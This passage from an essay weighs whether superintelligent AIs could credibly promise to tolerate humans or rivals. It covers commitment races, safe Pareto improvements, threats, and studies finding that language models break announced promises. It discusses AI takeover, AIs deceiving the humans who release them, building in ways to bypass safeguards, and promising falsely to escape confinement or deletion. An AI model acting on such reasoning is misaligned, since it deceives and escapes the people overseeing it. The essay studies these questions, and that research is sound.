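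The machine may lose much more than a planet by sparing humans, however, because doing so could slow its expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach. If alien civilizations are also expanding, he puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. Even these tiny fractions amount to far more than ten planets, and the simulators would have to raise the reward to match.

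Matolcsi lists other ways the plan could fail. The machine might think that simulators with different aims are just as likely, or it might ignore the argument. It might kill a great many people while seizing power, because it would rather lose part of the reward than be beaten by a rival.

The plan also depends on winners keeping their promises, though here the winners are human. Once humans have succeeded, rewarding simulated machines can't affect what happens in worlds where humans failed, and no one in those worlds can enforce the promise. A machine that has taken over Earth must therefore predict whether humans who no longer need the bargain would still keep their side of it.

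## Clashing promises, threats and agents that refuse to promise

Even agents that always keep their word can end up fighting if they have promised different things. Suppose A promises to leave a fifth of everything to any loser that has promised at least a fifth in return. B thinks a twentieth is enough, and promises that much to any agent whose promise protects B. B has promised less than A requires, so A owes B nothing. That means A's promise doesn't protect B, so B owes A nothing either. Both agents favor toleration, yet whichever wins can suppress the other without breaking its word.

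They could bargain over the share, but bargaining has its own dangers. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's, and the demands then add up to 120% of the resource.

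To avoid a clash, each AI could add an escape clause and demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But a rival that knows about the clause can make a high demand and wait for the AI to back down, so each AI may decide to leave the clause out.

### The race to commit

Some invented payoffs show why an agent might take this risk. Each agent either insists on 60% or stays flexible. A flexible agent accepts 40% from an insistent rival and splits evenly with a flexible one. If both insist, they fight a war that destroys everything. If the rival insists with probability *q*, an agent gets 60(1 − *q*) on average by insisting and 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q* by staying flexible, so insisting is better when *q* is below one fifth.

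If each agent puts *q* at 10%, each expects 54 from insisting and 49 from flexibility, so both insist and get nothing. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, stresses that a choice can be best given what an agent knows and still turn out badly for everyone. War is possible even when both agents have accurate beliefs. If each insists at random 20% of the time and both know this, neither can do better by changing its strategy, but they go to war 4% of the time.

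An agent can avoid the gamble by committing first, where its rival can see. The rival must then choose between 40 and nothing, so it gives way. The first agent could even demand 99%, because a rival that cares only about the outcome prefers 1 to nothing. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences will therefore race to commit. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might yield, and cowards, because they yield to any credible threat, however it came about.

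Whether an agent counts as committing first depends mostly on how little it has learned about its rivals when it commits, and only slightly on timing. Once it has worked out what a rival is committed to, it can only adapt. All the agents would benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each gains by committing while it still knows little about the others.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other judges bullying by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

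The difference between these standards can be small. Suppose an agent with linear utility and one with square-root utility are dividing a fixed stock, and both get nothing if they disagree. The linear agent gets about 67% under the Nash solution and about 62% under the other standard. If each agent insists on the standard that favors it, their demands add up to about 105%, so they fight over the extra 5%.

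Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. People rarely make devastating threats today, but he notes that an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, and that a powerful AI may have less reason to worry about retaliation or its reputation. His argument is strongest for agents that care only about consequences. An agent that refuses on principle to reward bullies gives them less reason to bully it, but its principle is also a commitment and can clash with another agent's.

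### Whether updateless agents escape

An updateless agent judges policies from the standpoint it had before it learned its situation, which could save it from some foolish commitments. If it once failed to consider a fairer way to divide the resource, it can adopt the policy that a wiser version of its earlier self would have chosen.

DiGiovanni argues that this doesn't end the race. An updateless agent can learn what its rival demands, but it won't change its own demand in response if being willing to do so would have weakened its bargaining position. When two such agents meet, each has in effect chosen without seeing the other's choice. In the example above, an agent that started with *q* at 10% would keep insisting even after it learned that its rival was insisting too. The trait that makes a winner keep a promise when doing so leaves it worse off can therefore also make it stick to a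 disastrous demand.

Some people propose that agents commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. For example, an agent that considers half fair could accept a demand for 60% with a probability just under five sixths. Its rival would then average slightly less than 50%, so it would gain nothing by asking for more. This works if the rival looks at the policy and chooses its best reply. DiGiovanni sees no reason to be confident of that, because the rival may have avoided looking for the same reason that the fair agent did. If the rival demanded 60% without looking, the two would fight about one time in six.

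Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, offers a way for agents with different standards of fairness to reach a deal. Suppose an agent thinks the fair outcome is worth 100 to each side. It would also accept an outcome worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other, then one worth 96 and 98, and so on. The other side never gets more than the agent considers fair, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its claims. The two may reach a deal that is wasteful but better than war. The agent also has to consider its rival's alternatives. Selling the rival half as many paperclips at a worse price is no deterrent if the rival can buy the other half from another seller on the same terms.

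### Replacing the fight

Agents that can't agree on a fair division may still be able to make their disagreements less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) ask whether people who send representatives to bargain for them could change the representatives' instructions in a way guaranteed to leave nobody worse off, without estimating how the representatives will play. They call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*.

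One version has four steps:

1. Each agent chooses the strategy it would have used anyway, including its demand.
2. The agents agree on a substitute for war that both prefer to a real one. They might simulate the war and honor the result, or hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance it would have had of winning.
3. They bargain using their original strategies.
4. If their demands are compatible, they carry out the deal. If not, they use the substitute.

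In the table, the agents have linear utility and are evenly matched, and a real war would destroy 40% of the resources. The last two columns give the share that A and B can each expect.

| Original demands (A, B) | With a real war | With a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 40%, 60% | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| 60%, 60% | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |
| 50%, 80% | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |

Neither agent does worse in any row, so they don't have to agree on what is fair or how likely each row is. The agreement saves resources that the war would have destroyed, but the loser of the lottery still gets nothing. Agents that also want toleration have to choose a substitute that leaves the loser a share.

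The guarantee also depends on the agents' demands staying the same, and a less damaging clash gives them a reason to demand more. In the earlier example, insisting was risky because a clash left both agents with nothing. If a clash instead leads to a lottery worth 50 to each, insisting is worth 10 more than flexibility whatever the rival does. An agent that would have been flexible for fear of a clash now insists, and its rival expects 50 instead of 60. A rival that foresees this will refuse the lottery.

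The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants agents to show that their demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part, which it calls *participation independence*. A stricter condition requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side would refuse. For example, an agent might demand 60% whether or not its rival takes part, but have chosen that figure only because it was counting on the lottery. It would meet the first condition but not the stricter one. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary. Both conditions are hard to verify because they concern what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose.

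### What readable programs can guarantee

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied when agents would choose such an arrangement for themselves. Their agents submit programs that read each other's code, as in program equilibrium, but the agents may be wrong about which programs the others will submit.

In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting, each on behalf of one side. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first side and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both sides get 0. Each side might send a program that insists on its favorite slot but gives way to a program that never gives way. If each side expects the other to send this program, its best reply is a program that never gives way. Both sides then send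 programs that never give way, and no meeting takes place. The programs can read each other's code, but this doesn't help because neither responds to what it reads.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. If the original programs clash, each side names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and its set can depend on the other side's program. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Naming sets instead of single outcomes avoids a second clash over which substitute to use.

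They prove that, under certain assumptions, each side is always willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both a minimum payoff. A side's minimum is what it gets from the efficient (Pareto optimal) outcome it likes least. In the scheduling game, each side's minimum is 1, the same as both get from slot 3. Accepting such a fallback is safe because it gives the other side no more than that side's minimum, or what it was already going to get if that is higher. The other side therefore has no reason to bargain harder in the hope of reaching the fallback.

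The proof assumes that each side is certain of two things. First, a program that won't renegotiate with it will treat it no worse for being willing to renegotiate. Second, if it adds the fallback to its set, the other side will either change nothing or only add fallback outcomes of its own. The proof also assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, submit their programs independently, and, when two programs seem equally good, prefer the one that accepts more outcomes.

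The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, has since listed doubts about these assumptions. An agent might base its demand on a crude fact about its rival, such as whether the rival accepts safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from rivals that do. The published program also offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The Center expects a conditional offer to fix this but has not yet confirmed it.

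The guarantee may not be worth much to agents who promise each other toleration. When two agents divide a fixed stock, each one's least preferred efficient outcome is the one where the other takes everything, so the guaranteed minimum is no better than complete surrender. It still rules out anything worse, such as a doomsday device that ruins what both sides value, but it doesn't secure the loser a share. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the minimum can't be raised in general, because agents may hold beliefs that prevent them from improving on it, and the agents still have to bargain over everything above it.

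Agents could also lose the chance to use these methods by making careless commitments early. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a safe Pareto improvement that required changing its values.

### Agents outside the promise

Some agents will not promise toleration. They may never have heard of such promises, or may expect to win without making one. A promiser that meets such an agent could leave it alone, withhold toleration from it, or punish it for refusing.

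The table uses the toleration game's payoffs to compare these policies toward an agent that suppresses others whenever it can. Punishment is assumed to reduce the outsider's payoff by 3 more than ordinary suppression would, and the promiser's payoff by 1. An outsider that joined would get 2.

| Policy toward outsiders | Outsider gets | Promiser gets | Outsider's gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
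| Leave alone | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Withhold toleration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Punish | −2 | 0 | 4 |

If promisers tolerate every outsider, a suppressor has no reason to join, because it is already tolerated without having to tolerate anyone in return. Withholding toleration from suppressors gives them a reason to join. It doesn't make promisers worse off, because in this game promisers would do better by suppressing anyway. This argument doesn't apply to outsiders that couldn't suppress anyone, such as a civilization without spaceflight.

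But withholding toleration won't persuade an agent that does better without the promise. A linear agent with a 60% chance of winning lowers its expected share from 0.60 to 0.58 if it promises to leave the loser a tenth. Its expected share without the promise is 0.60 even if it gets nothing when it loses. It will promise only if losing without having promised is worse for it than getting nothing, by more than 5% of the value of owning everything. A promiser could arrange that by threatening to destroy something the agent values elsewhere. The agent would then accept a deal that leaves it worse off than if nobody had proposed one.

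A promiser can reasonably be said to withhold a benefit, rather than extort, if it treats an outsider as it would have if nobody had thought of the promise. It extorts if it threatens to treat the outsider worse than that, and leave itself worse off, in order to change the outsider's mind. The same attack can count as either, depending on what the attacker would otherwise have done. A conqueror that would have attacked everyone anyway, but spares those who have promised, is only withholding toleration from the rest. An agent that would normally have left its small neighbors in peace, but now threatens to attack any that won't promise, is extorting a promise from them.

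### What a threat costs, and whether to ignore it

An agent that makes a threat loses out if the threat fails and it has to carry it out. Suppose another agent's promise is worth 0.13 to a square-root agent, as it was at even odds in the earlier example, and the square-root agent would lose 0.3 on average by carrying out a threat against a refuser. If the other agent would never have promised without the threat, making it is worthwhile only if there is at least a 70% chance that the other agent will give in.

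The danger of punishing an agent that refuses to promise depends on how easily it can hit back. Luke Perrin, a commenter on *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*, expects a weaker agent that could destroy 99% of a stronger one's star systems to bargain with it almost as an equal, since either could ruin both. If defense is easy and the weaker agent can destroy only its own systems, the stronger one can probably extort resources from it. Another commenter, moridinamael, thinks attack will almost always be easier than defense, which would make punishing a well-armed refuser very dangerous.

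A target can also make threats unprofitable by never giving in, which deters a threatener that knows this and cares about consequences. Kokotajlo accepts that a target can protect itself this way, but only if it commits before the threatener does. If the threatener has already bound itself, it will punish a target that refuses. A threatener may therefore prefer not to know its target's policy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* describes how agents can open or close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments before they bargain.

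The target also needs to know which demands are threats. An agent that ignored every condition would avoid extortion, but it would also lose the benefits of toleration, because "I will tolerate you only if you promise to tolerate me" is a condition too. Two agents that both refuse to be extorted could still fight if one of them mistakes an ordinary condition for a threat.

A safe Pareto improvement can make threats less harmful without requiring anyone to ignore them. An agent can give its successor a *surrogate goal*, a concern added mainly to attract threats. For example, the successor might dislike the destruction of one worthless asteroid slightly more than the loss of its home star. A threatener could then threaten the asteroid. If the successor refused to give in and the asteroid were destroyed, the original agent would lose nothing it cared about. The successor must be at least as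 likely to give in over the asteroid as over the star, because otherwise the threatener would go back to threatening the star. Adopting the goal after making other bargaining commitments may be too late, since an agent that no longer fears the threats could safely make bolder demands.

### Older Brother's vow

Older Brother threatens to destroy agents that won't promise to spare its makers, but it could have simply withheld toleration from them. That would have given young superintelligences a reason to promise without committing Older Brother to any war it would otherwise have avoided. Older Brother admits that its policy may be crazy, but tells 9-tsiak that it is "crazy with a gun pointed straight at your head". The threat is extortion if Older Brother would otherwise have left a refuser with its own star system.

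The vow could also make Older Brother a target. The commenter deciusbrutus argues that no sane AI would let another AI keep expanding if it knew the other had bound itself to attack in this way. A refuser that might have lived peacefully beside Older Brother would have a reason to strike first. Loquat, the commenter who thought carrying out the threat could lead to a losing war, adds that the makers of a young superintelligence might try to shut it down if it insisted on such a policy.

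9-tsiak objects at first, but gives in when Older Brother insists that it would carry out the threat. If 9-tsiak had a settled policy of refusing, a real Older Brother that could read it would gain nothing by threatening 9-tsiak. But the vow applies to every superintelligence, and Older Brother might have made it before it could study any of them. 9-tsiak's refusal would then have mattered only as a tiny part of Older Brother's estimate of how many agents would give in. So a policy of ignoring threats protects an agent well against a threatener that chooses its targets individually, but much less well against a blanket vow.

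9-tsiak opened the negotiation with a threat, sending designs for superweapons and demanding a large area of space. Older Brother responded by pointing out that both of them feared meeting someone stronger, rather than by giving in, and 9-tsiak agreed to compromise because each stood to gain. Agents that ignored all threats could still make that part of the agreement. They could also promise to spare young civilizations if this were a condition of toleration, but not if their only reason were fear of destruction.

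### Disputes over breach

Agents that have made compatible promises may still disagree about whether one has broken its promise. Seizing a neighbor's star is plainly interference, but many other acts are harder to classify. Older Brother worries that its makers might found a new religion after seeing nearby stars go out, which might change the values of the machine they later build. Under a standard this strict, almost any visible activity could count as interference. But under a loose standard, a winner could block a neighbor's sunlight with a structure and claim that it had never touched the neighbor's territory.

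Without an outside judge, each agent has to decide such cases for itself. The winner judges both its own conduct and whether the loser's promise was genuine. If it decides the promise was false, it can take everything. A winner whose utility is the square root of its share, and that promised the loser a tenth, gains about 0.05 in utility by doing so, which gives it a motive to judge the promise false.

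An unbiased winner could also make mistakes. Suppose 1% of losers made false promises, and the winner's test detects 99% of these but also wrongly condemns 5% of the losers that promised honestly. Five out of every six losers it condemns would then be honest, because honest losers are so much more common. A jointly built arbitrator would remove the winner's bias, but with the same test it would make the same errors.

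Between agents of similar strength, one mistake could start a long conflict. Kokotajlo mentions *grim trigger*, a policy of punishing a single offence forever, as the kind of commitment an AI could make much more easily than a person. Suppose two agents follow this policy, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other has broken the agreement. After a million years, the chance that they are still at peace is about 14%.

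Tit for Tat is less severe, but it also handles mistakes badly. If A wrongly thinks that B has suppressed it, A suppresses B in the next round, B retaliates, and they keep taking turns suppressing each other. In the toleration game, each then averages 1.5 per round, down from 2. They can break the cycle by sometimes ignoring an apparent breach. An agent that deliberately breaches gains 1, then loses 2 if the other retaliates in the next round. If the game is sure to continue, the agents can therefore ignore up to half of all apparent breaches without making cheating profitable.

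None of this protects a loser that can no longer retaliate. Such a loser would need the original promise to include a rule that the winner must keep tolerating it in cases of doubt. The rule would sometimes protect a liar, but the winner would then lose no more than the share it had promised anyway. With square-root utilities and a share of one tenth, the winner loses 0.05 by wrongly sparing a liar, while an honest loser loses 0.32, its entire utility, if the winner wrongly condemns it.

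## Whether a superintelligence could and would make the promise

A superintelligence might be unable to bind itself even if it wanted to, or it might see no reason to do so. It also matters who receives the promise. Two superintelligences of similar strength can inspect each other, and each has reason to fear losing. A much weaker party can't inspect the stronger one or give it anything to fear. Humans would probably be the weaker party, and most of the published argument is about them.

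### What a superintelligence could do

Optimists expect a superintelligence to be able to rewrite itself, open its reasoning to inspection, and predict other minds far better than people can. Self-rewriting is the most plausible of these, because a program can edit its own code. In *Honorable AI*, the AI safety writer Kaarel adds that an AI could copy itself and test a change on the copy, which is much safer than experimenting on itself.

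But an agent can change its code without knowing what the change will do. Developers don't understand most of what goes on inside today's neural networks, and a superintelligence that grew out of one might at first understand itself only slightly better. Kaarel thinks most people would go badly wrong if given powerful ways to improve themselves. They might come to see their friends and family much as they used to see ants.

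Small risks also add up. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the promise each time it rewrites itself, it has about a 37% chance of still having it after a thousand rewrites. To be 99% sure of keeping it through a million rewrites, the agent would need to lower that chance to about one in 100 million. It could reduce the overall risk by checking every new version against a fixed standard, or by rewriting itself less often.

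Inspection is harder to judge. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two superintelligences could make binding deals because each could read the other's mind and verify complex facts about it. They use FairBot's proofs only as a stand-in for whatever reasoning such agents would really use. They also warn people who hope to make an AI safe by proving theorems about it that no known theorem can be proved for an AI acting in an unknown environment and would also ensure that the AI is good for everyone. A toleration promise requires less than being good for everyone, but it also has to hold in unforeseen situations.

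A superintelligence would be better than a human at finding hidden motives when it inspects a rival, and at hiding its own when the rival inspects it. Nobody knows whether finding or hiding them gets easier as both sides become more capable. A promise between equals looks feasible if both keep their designs simple, but this is unproven.

A superintelligence may predict a human's decision very accurately, while the human has little idea what the superintelligence will do. When the gap in ability is large, only the stronger party can check whether the other will keep its promise.

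### What it would want

A superintelligence that may one day meet a stronger one has some reason to want insurance, and leaving a little for weaker agents would take almost none of its resources. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) asks an unfriendly AI to use about one millionth of its resources for humanity. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, that would be roughly the energy of 100,000 stars.

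An agent that makes the promise gives up little if it wins, but it also gets little if it loses to a stronger agent that would leave only the same small share. Suppose two rivals each promise the loser of a contest a millionth of everything. An agent with linear utility gains from this exchange only if it thinks it will probably lose. If having everything is worth 1, an agent with square-root utility values that millionth at 0.001 when it has nothing else, but at only 0.0000005 when it already has the rest. It therefore gains if it sees more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing.

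A secure lead could push the agent's doubt below even that level. The promise helps only if the agent meets a stronger one, the stronger one is willing to tolerate others, and its treatment of the agent depends on what the agent promised. If the agent gives each of these steps a 10% chance, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000, and the promise is still worth making. At 5% each, the combined chance is 1 in 8,000, which is too low to make the promise worthwhile.

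Turchin's arguments rely on larger stakes. Many resemble Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an enormous reward justifies a modest sacrifice. For example, the AI might be in a simulation that tests how it treats humans. Turchin traces this idea to Rolf Nelson, who publicly promised in 2007 that if humans ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity.

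Turchin considers two objections. The first is that an AI might ignore all small chances of huge payoffs so that nobody could use them to manipulate it. He replies that the chance of being in a simulation may not be small. The second is that such wagers cancel out, since a different story could give the AI an equally large reason to kill everyone. He answers that extinction is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares humanity can still change its mind.

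An uncertain AI has a good reason to wait before doing something irreversible. But that reason disappears once the AI has settled its doubts, and it doesn't require the AI to give people room to pursue their own values. The AI could keep its options open by storing human data, and one of Turchin's headings is "Kill us in reversible way". He estimates that publishing the message improves humanity's chances of survival by about 1%.

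### The case that an AI would break its promise to humans

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a young AI that is indifferent to people and still weak enough for them to shut down. The humans could let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it would promise to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against the deal, because they expect the AI to have neither a sense of honor nor a practical reason to keep its word.

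In their account, human honor is an accident of evolution. Keeping promises is useful when other people will remember, but natural selection couldn't easily produce a creature that kept its word only when its reputation was at stake. A general dislike of cheating was easier to produce. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, probably won't produce the same dislike. If it produced some preference about promises, they expect a superintelligence to satisfy it in a strange way that doesn't help humans, much as people satisfy their evolved appetites with ice cream.

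Yudkowsky and Soares add that human honor often fails when one side becomes much stronger. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. But they acknowledge that some European powers mostly kept their agreements, and that some rulers generously rewarded foreign supporters who were no longer useful. These examples show that honor is unreliable enough to make the deal dangerous, but not that training could never produce it. The prediction about gradient descent is plausible, but nobody has tested it on anything like a superintelligence.

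The argument about practical reasons doesn't depend on that prediction. Suppose a laboratory has built AI #1, and a reckless developer is two months from building AI #2, which would destroy both humanity and AI #1. AI #1 badly wants a deal and says it has bound itself. Even if it has, the humans can't tell it apart from an AI that is lying or mistaken about what it will do once it becomes a superintelligence.

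Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. If the salesman picked cars at random, buying would make sense as long as more than 80% of them worked. But this salesman can tell which customers know nothing about cars, and he brings them the broken ones. The buyer has to learn to tell good cars from bad. Hearing more assurances doesn't help, and neither does deciding that there is no other way to get a car.

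Yudkowsky and Soares think AI #1 would probably keep its deals only with agents that can tell whether it will, much as some salesmen might be honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else. Humans who would release an AI whether or not it would keep its promises give it no reason to keep them, as Soares argued about a machine's makers.

AI #1 could offer to teach the humans how to inspect it. But they would have to judge whether its methods were sound, and an AI clever enough to invent good safeguards could also build in a way to bypass them.

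An AI might promise sincerely and still fail to bind the superintelligence it becomes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honorable people and this way of talking still controls much of what they do. They don't expect it to keep that control once an AI is superintelligent. They compare the young AI's promise to one made at age four, which few adults would feel obliged to keep, though they warn against taking the analogy too far.

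Unlike a four-year-old, an AI might be able to rewrite its own motives before it grows. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that superintelligences can bind their later selves, so growth alone can't void every promise. But a young AI may not understand itself well enough to make a change that lasts.

### An agent that keeps its word to those who cannot read it

Kaarel argues that a certain kind of agent would keep its promise even to people who couldn't read its mind. In his plan, humans find an AI of roughly human ability, explain their situation, and ask it to destroy every attempt to build general AI for the next 1,000 years while disturbing human life as little as possible. Afterwards it would take half the universe and leave humans the other half. If it promises to do this, they release it.

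The agent needs to be honest and able to commit itself. It never lies, and it never deliberately confuses itself so that it can sincerely say something false. If it wants to become an agent that will do a certain thing, it can change itself into one and tell whether it has succeeded.

The humans ask the agent whether it will do what they want, and tell it that they won't release it otherwise. The agent can only answer truthfully. It prefers the deal to staying confined, so it changes itself into an agent that will carry out the deal. It then says yes, and later does what it said. It can form a lasting intention in order to get the reward for having it, which Kavka's toxin puzzle suggests people can't do.

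The humans must know that the agent is honest before it answers, since a dishonest AI would also say yes. If they do, they don't need to read its mind when it answers. Kaarel imagines running simulated evolutions, cut off from our world, and studying the intelligent creatures that emerge. Researchers would read the creatures' private essays on problems like Parfit's hitchhiker, check how well they had kept earlier promises, and reject any they had any doubts about. If the creatures suspected that outsiders were looking for honest agents, they would have a reason to pretend.

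The test would have to be extremely accurate. In a later discussion, Kaarel says that at least one in ten billion such creatures would be suitable. If the share is that low and the test passes every suitable creature, it must wrongly pass fewer than about one in ten billion of the others, or most creatures that pass will be unsuitable. A commenter is more hopeful, putting the share between one in a thousand and one in ten million. Even at one in a thousand, the test would have to wrongly pass fewer than about one in a thousand unsuitable creatures.

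Kaarel himself has many doubts. The promise might have to last for more than a million years of the agent's subjective time, the beneficiaries would be aliens to it, and it would face little punishment for breaking its word. He thinks most people who are normally very honorable would probably not keep such a promise. He can't name anyone he is more than 90% sure would make and keep it, and he doubts that he could honestly make it himself without years of preparation. He also doesn't know of a version of the plan that anyone could carry out before someone else built general AI.

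The argument also has a gap concerning fairness. A criminal gang could kidnap an agent that keeps its promises and demand that it promise them half its income for life. Kaarel answers that the agent should adopt a policy of refusing unfair deals, so that nobody has a reason to force them on it. But then the agent has to decide whether the humans' offer is fair. He recognizes that an agent facing confinement or deletion might consider itself entitled to say yes without meaning it.

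### TsviBT's objections

TsviBT, who debated the plan with Kaarel in comments on the essay and in private messages that Kaarel published, thinks it is more natural for an agent to be honest with those who can tell whether it is honest, and to deceive others when that benefits it. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem is very good at predicting what the traveller will do, but humans aren't good at predicting aliens.

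Kaarel replies with a driver who is less able to read people. She might watch the traveller through binoculars before approaching, or listen from a distance with a microphone while the traveller talks aloud about what people owe their rescuers. She drives up only to those whose private talk leaves little doubt that they would repay her. Humans would be doing something similar if they read the private discussions of a simulated civilization. Kaarel thinks such discussions would often be honest, because agents that lied to one another about how they would act couldn't think and plan together. He adds that an agent wants to receive offers even from those who can't read it, so it has a reason to become one that can truthfully say it will keep its side of the deal.

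TsviBT answers that human-level agents who closely resemble one another find it easy to deal honorably among themselves. They may sincerely talk about being honorable to everyone, but this is weak evidence of what they would do for aliens after growing beyond human level. This is a serious problem for the plan, because even someone who could read an agent's beliefs perfectly couldn't tell from them whether the agent was right about its own future.

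TsviBT also doubts that the agent *should* keep its word. TsviBT would consider making a false promise to escape from Baby-Eaters, fictional aliens that eat their own young, and would expect to abandon some commitments to such aliens after becoming wiser. Now suppose you have won the universe and, as promised, left one solar system to a machine that makes paperclips. You could take it back without losing the rest, and on reflection you conclude that every reasonable agent would approve. Would you still keep the promise?

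Kaarel doesn't fully answer this. He says he could commit himself the way someone commits to taking over the family business, by changing what he cares about. TsviBT finds this beautiful but thinks it is mainly a human trait, though other social species might share it.

Kaarel and TsviBT also disagree about whether an agent's growth would ruin the plan. Kaarel thinks his plan would be unharmed if an agent, once smarter, stopped dealing honestly with new aliens that can't read it but kept its old promises. He thinks the plan might survive even if the agent would abandon those promises as it grew, because the AI might not need to grow much. A very capable human-level mind that ran 100 times faster and could copy itself might get AI banned in about a year. TsviBT thinks a growing agent would quite likely abandon its old promises too, and that building an AI of specifically human level would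 itself be very hard.

The main disagreement is over who can be owed a promise. Kaarel holds that an agent can have reason to keep its word even to those who can't tell whether an agent keeps its promises. TsviBT denies Kaarel's premise that an agent that is honest and able to commit will make and keep agreements of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training will produce such an agent, or that a young AI could bind the superintelligence it becomes.

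Kaarel mostly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about present training methods. He expects that AIs trained on tests of integrity might look honorable but would overwhelmingly fail to act honorably when it mattered. His argument makes a good case that an honorable agent is possible, but gives little reason to expect anyone will build one soon.

### How language models treat their promises

One commenter on Kaarel's essay trusts conduct in ordinary situations more than essays about strange ones. The commenter suggests putting AIs in unusual situations that experimenters can set up, and checking whether they act as they said they would. Researchers can run the same AI thousands of times without it remembering earlier trials. Several groups have recently run simpler tests, in which language models could gain by breaking their word.

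Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-round games. In one game, players could contribute to a common pool, but each did better by giving nothing. The researchers assigned every player a public announcement, told the model what the others had announced, and let it choose privately. They ran each situation five times and used the model's most common choice.

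In groups of three to five players, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of situations on average. In games with only two options, they did so in more than 70% of the cases where they could gain from it. A separate model, GPT-5.1, reviewed the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures and usually found no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. An AI's stated reasoning may therefore not reveal whether it will keep its word.

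The 56.6% figure overstates how selfish the models were. In one game, a single volunteer is enough to save the group, so a player who has promised to volunteer can back out without harm if someone else has promised too. The models also didn't choose their promises, which were assigned to them. Shi and colleagues think models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too, but a model might treat an assigned announcement as just one of the rules of a puzzle.

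*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second study by many of the same researchers, addressed this by having three models each write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, in six ten-round games. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually planned to do so, and in the conditions with the most deception more than 90% of departures were planned. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as mere talk, and the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

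Such a mismatch would endanger a toleration promise, because one side could think it was bound while the other thought it had only been talking. Written contracts don't solve the problem either. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models negotiated agreements and then violated them when convenient. Forbidding violations, or having the models deal with each other repeatedly, made them more reliable but often left them with much less of what they wanted.

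Some broken promises may be mistakes. In one trial in *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while the other player cooperated. In another, Claude referred to mutual defection as cooperation, so it may have misunderstood the game. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that a model could never have kept because it lacked the necessary abilities. A young AI might likewise be unable to keep a sincere promise about how it would behave as a superintelligence.

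All this is decent evidence that current training doesn't reliably produce agents that keep their word when breaking it would benefit them, but it is weak evidence about a superintelligence. The models couldn't rewrite themselves or inspect one another, and nothing they valued was at stake beyond a game score. A more capable agent might better understand why being trustworthy is in its interest, or it might be better at spotting when it isn't. Good results would also be hard to interpret, since a model could keep small promises in tests and break a large one after it had won.

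### Whether AIs could believe human promises

A mutual promise also requires the AI to trust the humans. It now has good reason not to, because humans control what it sees and remembers and often test it with made-up situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that AI companies never deceive their models about deals, and that they choose a special phrase to use only when telling the truth. It also suggests that they compensate AIs that are harmed by helping them, especially if someone deceived the AI.

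Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules for a company. Only designated staff could use the special honesty markers, filters would remove them from everyone else's messages, and a compliance officer would publish a quarterly report. The company would also save the weights of every model it deployed so that it could compensate the models later.

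In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests that a company sign contracts with people the AI trusts. If the AI does safe and useful work, the company pays these people, and they spend the money as the AI asks. Courts can enforce the company's contracts with them, but not their promises to the AI.

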